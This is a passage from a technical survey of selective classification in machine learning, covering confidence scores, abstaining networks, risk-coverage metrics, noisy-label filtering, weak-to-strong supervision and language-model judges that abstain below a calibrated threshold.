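The network predicts the class with the largest softmax probability p_k, and that probability is the usual confidence score. If the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, thresholding this score would be Chow's rule. Training moves the outputs towards the true probabilities, but they may still be far off.

Another common score is the gap between the two largest softmax probabilities or the two largest logits. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, trace the logit gap to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1990. With two classes, the highest probability and both gaps always rank inputs in the same order. With three or more, the rankings can differ. In an example from *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22.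 The first image has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger probability gap (0.32 versus 0.21). If the probabilities are accurate, the model is more likely to be right about the first image.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes the standard score, which averages the networks' softmax outputs and then takes the highest average. If three of five networks give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05, this score is only 0.59, even though each network is confident by itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also lists a score that takes each network's highest probability first and then averages. That score is 0.95 in this example, so it does not reflect the disagreement at all.

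Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Another method reduces this computation by training only one network. It saves copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and counts how often their predictions differ from the final one. An input gets a high score if its predicted label settled early and a low score if the label kept changing. The system must still run every checkpoint on each new input.

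### Training a network to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv built *SelectiveNet* (2019), a network with separate outputs for the answer f(x) and for a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1. It answers if g(x) is above 0.5. Its training loss for a target coverage κ has the form

α·[R + λ·max(0, κ − G)²] + (1 − α)·H.

Here G is the average of g over the training examples, and R is the average loss on the answers, weighted by g. Lowering g on a difficult example reduces its weight in R. The middle term penalizes coverage G below the target κ. For example, with κ = 0.8, G = 0.7 and λ = 32, it adds 0.32 to the bracket. Without this term, the network could make R small by accepting only a few easy examples.

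H is the loss of a third output, which predicts the label for every training example and is not used after training. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that without this output, the network would focus on the examples it accepts before learning useful basic features, and would overfit those examples. The constraint applies to the average of g, not to the share of inputs with g above 0.5, so a designer who needs exact coverage should still set the threshold on separate data.

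Deep Gamblers, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2019, adds an "abstain" output to the softmax. If p_y is the output for the true label and p₀ the output for abstaining, the loss on one example is

−log(p_y + p₀/o),

where the payoff o is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of classes. The name comes from betting. The network divides its money among the classes and can hold some back, and a winning bet pays o times the stake.

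If the true class probabilities were known, the ideal abstain output p₀ would be 1 whenever no class had a probability above 1/o, where o is the payoff. With o = 1.25, this threshold is 0.8, which matches Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2. For two classes at this payoff, the ideal p₀ is five times the chance of error when that chance is below 20%, and 1 when it is above. The abstain output therefore ranks inputs correctly below 20% but gives all inputs above it the same value, so a designer who wants high coverage would need a larger payoff or another score.

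*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) uses an extra output too, but guides it with the network's own earlier predictions. For each training example it keeps a running average t of the probability the network has given to the example's label. The loss is

−[t·log p_y + (1 − t)·log p₀].

The loss is lowest when p_y = t and p₀ = 1 − t, where t is the average probability the network has given the example's label so far. If that average is 0.3, training pushes the abstain output p₀ towards 0.7. Examples with a low average include ambiguous inputs and inputs with wrong labels.

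All three methods change the classifier as well as the selection rule, and either change could explain their better results. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2023) investigated this by training networks with these methods, then ignoring the learned selection output and ranking inputs by the classifier's own softmax scores. This improved selective performance. The paper concludes that the gain comes from training a classifier that generalizes better, not from the selection mechanism.

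This fits the earlier argument that a separate abstention function helps most when the classifier comes from a restricted class, since deep networks are much more flexible. *ShiftGuard* (2026) likewise notes that simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons once the classifiers are well trained. Most such comparisons use ordinary test images, but the benchmark in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) adds corrupted images and images altered by an attacker.

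### The perfect-ordering curve

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of inputs. A perfect ranking would put all its right answers ahead of all its wrong ones. Accuracy would then be 100% at any coverage up to 90%. At 95% coverage, the classifier would have to accept some errors, and its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. In general, with accuracy a at full coverage, the perfect-ordering curve gives an accuracy of

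- 1 at coverage φ ≤ a;
- a/φ at coverage φ > a.

No ranking of the same answers can do better than this curve. But when labels are random, even Chow's rule falls short of it, because a perfect ranking requires knowing in advance how each label will turn out.

Several measures sum up a risk-coverage curve in one number:

- AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage.
- E-AURC, or excess AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors.
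- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.
- AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, replaces selective risk with the error mass, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs.

Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other metrics. In this example, three classifiers answer the same ten inputs. Classifiers A and B each make one error, which A gives its seventh-highest confidence score and B its third-highest. Classifier C makes four errors and gives them its four lowest scores.

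| Classifier | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.67 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.22 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.113 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

C has the best E-AURC and AUROC because its ranking is perfect, even though it is wrong four times as often as the others. A has the best AURC and AUGRC, but these two measures rank B and C differently. C has a better AURC than B because B's confident error is one of its first three answers, which greatly increases its selective risk at low coverage. B has a better AUGRC than C because it makes fewer errors overall.

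Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They argue that selective risk suits a single threshold but should not be averaged over many. With ten inputs, an error with the highest score adds 29 times as much to AURC as an error with the lowest score, and ten times as much to AUGRC. In large samples with error rate e,

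AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2,

so for a fixed set of answers, AUGRC and AUROC always prefer the same score.

The confidence score with the best AUROC may not have the best AURC. Suppose a classifier makes two errors on ten inputs. Ranked from most to least confident, the errors come first and last under one score, and fourth and sixth under another. The first score has the better AUROC (0.50 against 0.44, where higher is better), but the second has the better AURC (0.17 against 0.30, where lower is better).

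*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) warns that raw AURC mixes ranking quality with accuracy, since making fewer errors lowers AURC even when the ranking is no better. E-AURC does not fully remove this effect. With a random ranking, a classifier with accuracy a has an E-AURC of −a·ln a, which is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.347 at 50%. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide E-AURC by its value for a random ranking. Their normalized measure, NAURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

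NAURC is better for comparing scores across classifiers, while AURC or AUGRC is better for choosing a complete system. A designer who already knows the required coverage still needs the curve itself, because two curves can cross.

### Explaining the gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot's October 2025 paper tries to explain the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the perfect-ordering curve at a given coverage. It bounds the gap by a sum of five terms. Let q(x) be the chance that the classifier's answer at x is right. For two classes, the terms are:

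- label noise, the average of 1 − max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over accepted inputs;
- model capacity, the average of |q(x) − η(x)| over accepted inputs;
- ranking, the average of q over the best possible choice of inputs at that coverage, minus its average over the inputs actually accepted;
- sampling, C·√(ln(1/δ)/n) for n test examples and some constant C;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes between training and test data.

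The earlier example with inputs from 0 to 10 gives a simple test of the first three terms. Its classifier is the Bayes classifier. Answering only at a distance of 3 or more from the boundary gives 40% coverage and 25% selective risk, and a perfect ordering would make no errors at that coverage. The gap is therefore 25 percentage points, but the bound is much larger:

| Term | Value, in percentage points |
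|---|---|
| Label noise | 25 |
| Model capacity | 45 |
| Ranking | 20 |
| Sum | 90 |

The capacity term should be zero because no model can beat the Bayes classifier, but it isn't, because q(x) equals η(x) only where the classifier predicts 1. Where it predicts 0, q(x) is 1 − η(x), so even a correct prediction with η(x) = 0.05 adds 0.90 to the average. Replacing |q(x) − η(x)| with max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) − q(x) fixes this and reduces the sum to 45 points. That is still 20 points too high because the formula counts poor ranking twice. The noise term already includes its effect, since that term would be only 5 points if the classifier had accepted the cleanest inputs.

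The printed bound can also be too small. Suppose η(x) = 0.4 everywhere and the classifier always answers 1. It is right 40% of the time, so a perfect ordering would reach 100% accuracy at 40% coverage, and the gap is 60 points. The noise term is 40 points and the other two are zero, so the bound fails. Correcting the capacity term raises the sum to 60. However, the corrected noise and capacity terms always add up to the selective risk, which can never be smaller than the gap. The ranking term is then unnecessary, and the bound reduces to the fact that the gap is at most the selective risk.

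The first step of Rabanser and Papernot's proof gives a more useful formula, in which the gap is exactly the ranking term plus the amount by which the best ranking by q(x) falls short of perfect ordering. In the example these are 20 and 5 points, so most of the gap comes from ranking by distance.

Another problem is that the sampling term depends only on the number of test examples, n, even though the accuracy estimate becomes less certain at low coverage, where the classifier answers few of those examples.

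### What the experiments found

The experiments in the same paper vary most of these sources directly, so they remain useful despite the faults in the formula.

To study noise, Rabanser and Papernot increased the overlap between two interlocking crescents of artificial data. They also tested image classifiers on the photographs that human labellers disagreed about most. More noise lowered the accuracy-coverage curve in both cases. They also tested Google's Gemma 3 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the 4-billion-parameter model, E-AURC was 0.107 on the whole exam, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

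A random ranking has an E-AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy. A value of 0.316 therefore means a NAURC of at least 0.86, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was little better than random at finding its errors. However, the researchers sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed on them, so the "noisy" quarter probably includes hard questions with clear answers.

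To study capacity, they compared small and large networks on the crescents and on two sets of photographs, and the larger networks came closer to perfect ordering. They found the same with Gemma on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The last column below divides their E-AURC by −a·ln a to remove the effect of accuracy:

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | E-AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
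| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model has the smaller gap, but its NAURC is the same on one test and slightly worse on the other. It makes fewer errors but is no better at ranking them.

To study ranking, Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Rescaling the scores left the gap almost the same as using the plain highest softmax probability. Self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. Part of the ensemble's advantage may again come from accuracy, since the researchers measured the gap by E-AURC. Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that ensembles may simply be better classifiers, with no special advantage in estimating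 uncertainty.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small extra network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If the extra network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the score misses information in the features. During training on CIFAR-100, the extra network's advantage grew for the plain softmax score but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On photographs of 196 car models, it stayed near zero only for ensembles.

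The experiments on changes in the data used moved and distorted crescents, corrupted photographs, and, for a cancer detector, tissue images from another hospital. The gap grew as the changes became more severe.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy of the answers that receive it, so 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. Calibration alone does not make a score useful for abstention. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs and gives every input a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't separate errors from right answers.

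A strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring every score, keeps the inputs in the same order, so the classifier accepts the same inputs at any coverage and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Rabanser and Papernot say that such rescaling still reduces their capacity term, but they define that term using only the answers, the label probabilities and the accepted inputs, none of which change. Rescaling can help by making the scores more accurate, which matters when a designer abstains below a fixed score, such as 0.8 for an abstention penalty of 0.2.

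Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, so the classifier can no longer rank those inputs by confidence.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number T before the softmax. With two classes, the highest probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the logit gap. A larger Δ always gives a higher score, so T can't change the order. With more classes, the highest probability is

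1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ_j/T)),

where Δ_j is the amount by which the top logit exceeds that of class j and the sum covers all the other classes. A high temperature gives more weight to how many rivals there are, and a low one to how close the nearest rival is.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. One input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the scores are 0.576 and 0.512, so the classifier accepts the first input before the second. At T = 3 the scores are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order.

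Changing the softmax temperature T can swap the order of two inputs' confidence scores. One argument that such swaps are rare is that two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't show that swaps are rare, because the order stays reversed after the temperature passes such a point, so a swap needs only a crossing somewhere between the old temperature and the new one. With many classes, this doesn't require unusual logits. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. One input's top logit is 5 above all the others, and a second input's is 1 above a single rival and 12 above the rest. At T = 1, the first input scores 0.13 and the second 0.73, but at T = 0.5 the first scores 0.96 and the second 0.88.

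Cattelan and Silva found large effects of this kind in some of the 84 image classifiers they tested on ImageNet. They used 5,000 images to tune the scores and 45,000 to test them. EfficientNet-V2-XL was one of the more accurate classifiers, but its highest softmax probability ranked errors so badly that selective risk never fell below 5%, however often it abstained. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, had no such problem. The table gives NAURC for both:

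| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Same, with T chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, with T chosen for lowest AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit gap | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalized logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

To compute the normalized logit, Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean from the logits and divide them by their p-norm, (Σ|z_k|^p)^(1/p). They choose p using the tuning images. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% selective risk at 55.3% coverage.

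The choice of temperature explains much of the apparent conflict with Rabanser and Papernot, who used temperature scaling for calibration. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the temperature that gave the lowest AURC cut NAURC by more than half, while the one chosen for calibration cut it by only a fifth.

Tuning gave a noticeable gain for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including VGG16, the designer should keep the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. With the scores chosen this way, ranking the classifiers by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The poor confidence scores came mainly from underconfidence, which seems to arise when a network spreads too much probability over unlikely classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training methods that replace definite labels with softer ones, but did not establish this.

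### Likelihood-ratio scores

If the softmax outputs are unreliable, a designer can look at where the network makes its errors. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh turn their likelihood-ratio rule into practical scores. They represent each input by the features the network computes just before its answer. An older score from research on unfamiliar inputs measures the distance from these features to those of the nearest training examples. Heng and Soh instead compare the input's distance to training examples the network classified correctly with its distance to those it got wrong.

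Let u be the distance from an input to its k-th nearest correctly classified example, and v the distance to its k-th nearest misclassified one. The score, called Δ-KNN, is

log v − log u.

If v is three times u, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score relates to the likelihood ratio because density can be estimated by counting neighbours. In D dimensions, a ball of radius u has a volume proportional to u^D, so the density of correctly classified examples near the input is roughly proportional to 1/u^D. The log ratio of the two densities is then D·(log v − log u) plus a constant, which ranks inputs in the same order as the score. The relationship becomes exact only with unlimited data. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances over the k nearest examples, with k between 25 and 50.

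A related score, Δ-MDS, measures distances to class averages under the assumption that the features are normally distributed. Heng and Soh also add either score to the logit gap. They prove that such a sum is optimal if the relevant densities multiply together in a particular way. The sum can help because the two scores being added misrank different inputs. If both already ranked inputs by the true likelihood ratio, adding them would not change the order.

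The table gives NAURC for two image classifiers on ImageNet and for a text classifier on Amazon product reviews:

| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.542 | 0.256 | 0.368 |
| Logit gap | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0.376 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.686 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.230 | 0.187 | 0.374 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.358 |

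Comparing right and wrong examples works much better than measuring distance alone. However, switching from the softmax score to the logit gap, which doesn't require this comparison, gives 83% of the total gain for CLIP and 98% for EVA. On the reviews, the logit gap is slightly worse than the softmax score, and the best combination Heng and Soh tried, Δ-MDS plus the softmax score, only lowers NAURC from 0.368 to 0.354.

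The new scores also need labelled examples that the network gets wrong, and a network that fits its training set almost perfectly has few of these. Heng and Soh tested how much data the CLIP scores need. With 1% of the labelled images, Δ-KNN plus the logit gap had a NAURC of 0.229, still better than the logit gap alone. With 0.1%, or roughly one image per class, its NAURC was 0.245, almost the same as that of the logit gap. Δ-MDS plus the logit gap was much less robust, with a NAURC of 0.638 at 1%, because it has to estimate averages for every class.

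## Training only on labels that can be trusted

A learner can also ignore some of its training labels. Where labels carry almost no information, it makes sense both to ignore them in training and to abstain on new inputs. But if the labels are wrong only in the training data, perhaps because an annotator was careless, the learner should ignore them and still answer new inputs.

Take the earlier example with inputs from 0 to 10, where 55% of the labels from 8 upwards are 1. If the outcomes are that random, abstaining there lowers selective risk. Now suppose the true label from 8 upwards is always 1, and an annotator got 45% of them wrong. Predicting 1 there is then always correct, and abstaining reduces coverage by 20% without preventing any errors. The training data look the same in both cases, and a calibration set from the same annotator would show a 45% error rate there in both. To tell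 the cases apart, the designer has to know how the labels arose or have someone relabel a sample.

### Regions with little label information

In *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues study noise that is also present at test time. One of their examples is cancer research, where laboratories routinely test only the most popular gene mutations. For patients whose disease comes from other mutations, the outcome can look random given the test results.

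In their model, each label is either genuine, so that it equals f\*(x) for a fixed rule f\*, or a coin flip. The chance that it is genuine is 1/2 + λ(x) for informative inputs and 1/2 − λ(x) for uninformative ones, where λ(x) is at most 1/2 and above some constant λ̄ > 0. Since a coin flip is wrong half the time, the label differs from f\*(x) with probability 1/4 − λ(x)/2 for informative inputs and 1/4 + λ(x)/2 for uninformative ones. At λ = 1/2, informative inputs have clean labels and uninformative ones have purely random labels. At λ = 0.1, the error rates are 20% and 30%. The model therefore resembles Massart noise, except that no input has an error rate in a gap around 25%.

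The learner trains a predictor and a selector without being told which inputs are informative, so the selector has to learn from the predictor's mistakes. Its loss is β for each wrong answer it accepts and 1 for each right answer on which it abstains. If the predictor is wrong at x with probability e, the expected loss is βe for accepting and 1 − e for abstaining, so the best selector accepts where e is below 1/(1 + β). With β = 3, the threshold is 1/4, the middle of the gap.

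Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier selective prediction, where an expert has to set the balance between coverage and accuracy. But for a fixed predictor, minimizing their loss is the same as minimizing the Chow risk with an abstention penalty of 1/(1 + β). Because of the gap, the penalty can be set less precisely. With λ̄ = 0.3, any threshold between 10% and 40% selects the same inputs.

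They prove that the selector with the lowest training loss comes close to the best one. For λ̄ = 1/2, β = 3, and 1,000 candidates each for the selector and the predictor, about 570,000 examples bring its expected loss within 0.01 of the minimum with 90% probability. Each wrongly treated input adds at least 2λ̄ = 1 to the loss, so the selector then treats at most 1% of inputs wrongly. The theorem assumes the predictor already agrees closely with f\* on informative inputs. If half of the inputs are informative, it may disagree with f\* on only 0.08% of them.

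Retraining the predictor on the accepted examples should improve it further. If λ(x) stays below 1/2 − h, a second theorem lowers the upper bound on the predictor's disagreement with f\* on informative inputs by a factor of h², or 0.01 for h = 0.1. The condition on λ(x) excludes regions where labels are pure coin flips. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the disagreement itself falls.

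In practice, Zhang and colleagues train two neural networks in turn:

1. Train the predictor, weighting each example by the selector's output, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Mark each training example according to whether the prediction matches the label.
3. Train the selector to predict these marks, giving mismatches the weight β, and return to step 1.

The predictions of a network that memorizes its training labels would match all of them, so the marks would be useless. Averaging the marks over the last ten passes through the data helps with this problem.

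To test whether the selector finds the informative inputs, the researchers gave random labels to photographs of house-number digits 5 to 9 and left the labels for 0 to 4 clean. They measured average precision, which is 1 if the selector ranks every informative image above the rest. With 28,400 informative images, the new method scored 0.993 and an ordinary network's confidence scored 0.991. With about 2,300, the scores were 0.972 and 0.952. Confidence alone therefore performs well on this test, and the new method helps mainly when data is scarce.

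On real data, the results depend on coverage. The table shows selective risk on loans from the company Lending Club:

| Coverage | Alternating training | Ordinary confidence | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 28.4% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 31.2% | 24.1% |
| 90% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 22.9% |

The new method is best for a lender who wants answers only on the clearest tenth of loans. At 50% coverage and above, self-adaptive training performs much better because its classifier is more accurate, although its confidence score ranks inputs so poorly that abstaining increases its selective risk.

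### Removing wrong labels from the training data

When only the training labels are corrupted, the usual remedy is to find the wrong ones and train on the rest. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize individual labels, so an example whose label doesn't fit those patterns has a high loss early in training. The small-loss rule therefore keeps the examples with the lowest loss. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) calls it widely adopted.

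Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, let the network abstain on training examples instead. Their deep abstaining classifier has an extra output p₀ for abstaining. If p_y is the output for the given label, the loss on one example is

−(1 − p₀)·log(p_y/(1 − p₀)) − a·log(1 − p₀).

The first part is the ordinary loss, scaled down as the network abstains more, and the second is a penalty for abstaining. When p₀ is near 0, training raises it if −log p_y exceeds a. With a = 1, this happens when the network gives the label a probability below 37%. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that if a is fixed, the network eventually abstains on everything or on nothing. They therefore raise a gradually and use a validation set with clean labels to decide when to stop.

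The network can learn which features go with unreliable labels. In one experiment, the researchers smudged 10% of the training photographs and gave those random labels. The network learned to abstain on almost exactly the smudged test images. When the researchers removed the examples it had abstained on and trained an ordinary network on the rest, accuracy improved. In another experiment, they gave every training image of a monkey a random label, and the network abstained on about 80% of new monkey images. An ordinary network classified many of these with a confidence above 0.9 and was usually wrong, so a confidence threshold would have let those errors through.

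The network is right to abstain on a smudged image if the smudge makes the object unrecognizable. But if smudges only mark a batch of training images with unreliable labels, the network is abstaining on images it could have classified had it been trained on clean labels.

For labels corrupted at random, Thulasidasan and colleagues used the classifier only as a filter. They discarded the training examples whose labels it still got wrong when its abstain output was left out, then trained a new network on the remainder:

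| Images | Random labels | Discarded | Noise left | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filtered | Accuracy, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 24% | 1% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 75% | 16% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 77% | 3% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% |

At 20% noise, the filter performs as well as one that is told which labels are wrong. With more noise or more classes, it performs much worse than that ideal filter.

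Newer methods rely less on the loss of a single example. Some check whether an example's label fits those of its neighbours in the network's feature space, and others check whether differently trained models agree on it. Many of these checks process the whole training set before every pass, which is slow for large collections. Researchers have also become less willing to discard data. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) separates clean from noisy examples and has the language model GPT-4o relabel the noisy ones, with clean examples in the prompt as a guide. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) trains an image-text matching model on data that the model itself selects. It repeats the selection as the model improves, and mixes the probably clean pairs with varied examples from the whole collection.

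### Labels from a weaker model

Labels increasingly come from another model, whose errors are rarely random and can harm training more than the same number of random errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained linear "student" classifiers on labels for science questions from a weaker classifier that used only some of the students' features. The students could reproduce the weaker classifier's errors, and they were hardly more accurate than it was. When the researchers instead used correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the weak labels' accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

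Random label errors average out over similar examples. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority label among nine similar examples is right about 90% of the time. If 30% of labels are wrong but the errors all fall on one kind of question, the majority label for that kind is always wrong, and more data increases the student's confidence in the wrong answer.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use weak labels only where the strong model seems unlikely to answer correctly. They ask the strong model questions from another dataset with known answers, and train a classifier to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the predicted probability of a correct answer to a new question is above 0.8, they train the strong model on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels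 of similar questions.

The tests used questions on science (SciQ) and on reading passages (BoolQ and CosmosQA), all turned into yes-or-no form. The strong model was Qwen-14B, with 14 billion parameters, and the weak model was Qwen-1.8B. The classifier learned from the ARC science questions. The table gives accuracy on new questions:

| Training of the strong model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
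| Weak labels only | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Best competing method | 89.6% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Weak labels, plus the ARC task without selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Selected labels | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The weak model scored 83.8%, 78.9% and 79.1%. Selection did best on all three datasets, but on BoolQ it beat the best competitor by only 0.06 points. In the third row, the strong model also learned to predict its own correctness on ARC but didn't use the predictions to choose labels. That extra training accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over weak labels on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and one third on CosmosQA. The rest comes from the improved labels.

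When the supervisor was GPT-2, a much weaker and older model, the method closed 65% of the performance gap on SciQ between the weak model and a model trained on true labels, but only 15% on BoolQ.

The method also requires the classifier to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on the two reading tasks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on GSM8K reached 0.69, so part of the failure comes from the change of task.

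*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to choose the most accurate of several weak supervisors. It considers a student that predicts a number and learns the function in a linear class that is closest to its labels. The student's squared error is the error it would have with perfect labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the class can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error does not affect the student.

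Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 4.1 and supervisor B has a squared error of 1, but the student can represent only 0.1 of A's error and all of B's. Learning from A then adds 0.1 to the student's error, while learning from B adds 1, even though B is about four times as accurate. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. All their experiments are synthetic, and their theory covers squared loss and linear students, so their results don't establish how large the effect is for language models.

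### Language-model judges that abstain

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers people would prefer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) accept the model's verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they use about 500 comparisons labeled by humans and test thresholds from strict to lenient with the binomial bound, as described earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then agrees with the human majority on at least a chosen share of the comparisons where its verdict is accepted.

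The coverage depends on the confidence score. A judge's own probability for its verdict is usually too high, so Jung and colleagues use a method called Simulated Annotators, which prompts the model five times, each time with example verdicts from a different person, and averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on a set of general requests, this raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Example verdicts chosen at random gave 0.71, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. But on summaries of online posts, random verdicts gave almost no gain, while real ones raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76.

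A cascade cuts the cost. A small model judges first, and a comparison moves to a larger model only if the smaller one abstains. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with δ = 0.1, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Task and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, observed error only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
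| Summaries, 90% | Cascade with binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers, 85% | GPT-4, observed error only | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chat answers, 85% | Cascade with binomial bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold chosen from the observed error rate, without a safety margin, misses the target about half the time. Using the bound to choose the threshold meets the target at the guaranteed rate, with similar coverage. On the chat answers, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but the cascade still cost about 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about everything, because it used five prompts per model. With one prompt per model, it costs about a third less than GPT-4 and covers 60.9%.

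The guarantee assumes that new comparisons resemble the calibration set. When calibrated on answers from some chat models and tested on answers from others, the method still met its target in more than 90% of splits. But the accepted comparisons are not a random sample, so a model's win rate among them can differ from its win rate overall.

### Hard examples and consistent errors

Filters based on loss or confidence tend to discard unusual examples with correct labels and keep wrong labels that follow a regular pattern.

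Filtering can discard many correct examples. On CIFAR-100 with 60% random labels, the deep abstaining classifier kept 23% of the data, and 3% of those examples had wrong labels. It therefore discarded about 18 of every 40 correctly labeled examples. In the monkey experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues didn't retrain on the filtered data because filtering would have removed the whole class.

A better filter reduces this loss. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *NLNL*, first train the network to rule out a random class other than each image's given label. If there are ten classes and the given label is wrong, this instruction is still correct eight times out of nine. The network therefore memorizes fewer errors, and its confidence better separates clean from noisy labels.

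With 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, their filter caught 93% of the errors. About 15% of what it discarded was correctly labelled, but this was less than 2% of all correct labels. Kim and colleagues also keep the discarded images and give them new labels, predicted by a network trained on the rest. This avoids losing a class of images entirely, provided that some of its correct labels survive the filter. The correct labels lost could still come mostly from rare kinds of image. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) focuses on examples that are correctly labelled but hard to learn, and the varied examples that Nicolicioiu and colleagues mix in serve a similar purpose.

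Some hard examples should be dropped because people disagree about them too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each chat comparison. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority where the judge gave a verdict, and 82% where it abstained. With so few people, even random verdicts would produce majorities of about 70 to 75%. The judge therefore abstains more on contested comparisons, but it also abstains on many where people largely agree.

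Consistent errors are harder to deal with than random ones. The deep abstaining classifier abstained on the monkeys because their labels were random. If every monkey had been labeled "dog", the network could have learned that rule, which would have kept the loss low and left little reason to abstain. When Burns and colleagues put the errors on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's natural errors.

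Comparing several sources of labels to guard against errors isn't possible when all the labels come from one frozen model. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) describes this setup as typical of current work with models that label images. Relabelling with GPT-4o has the same limitation if GPT-4o's own errors are consistent.

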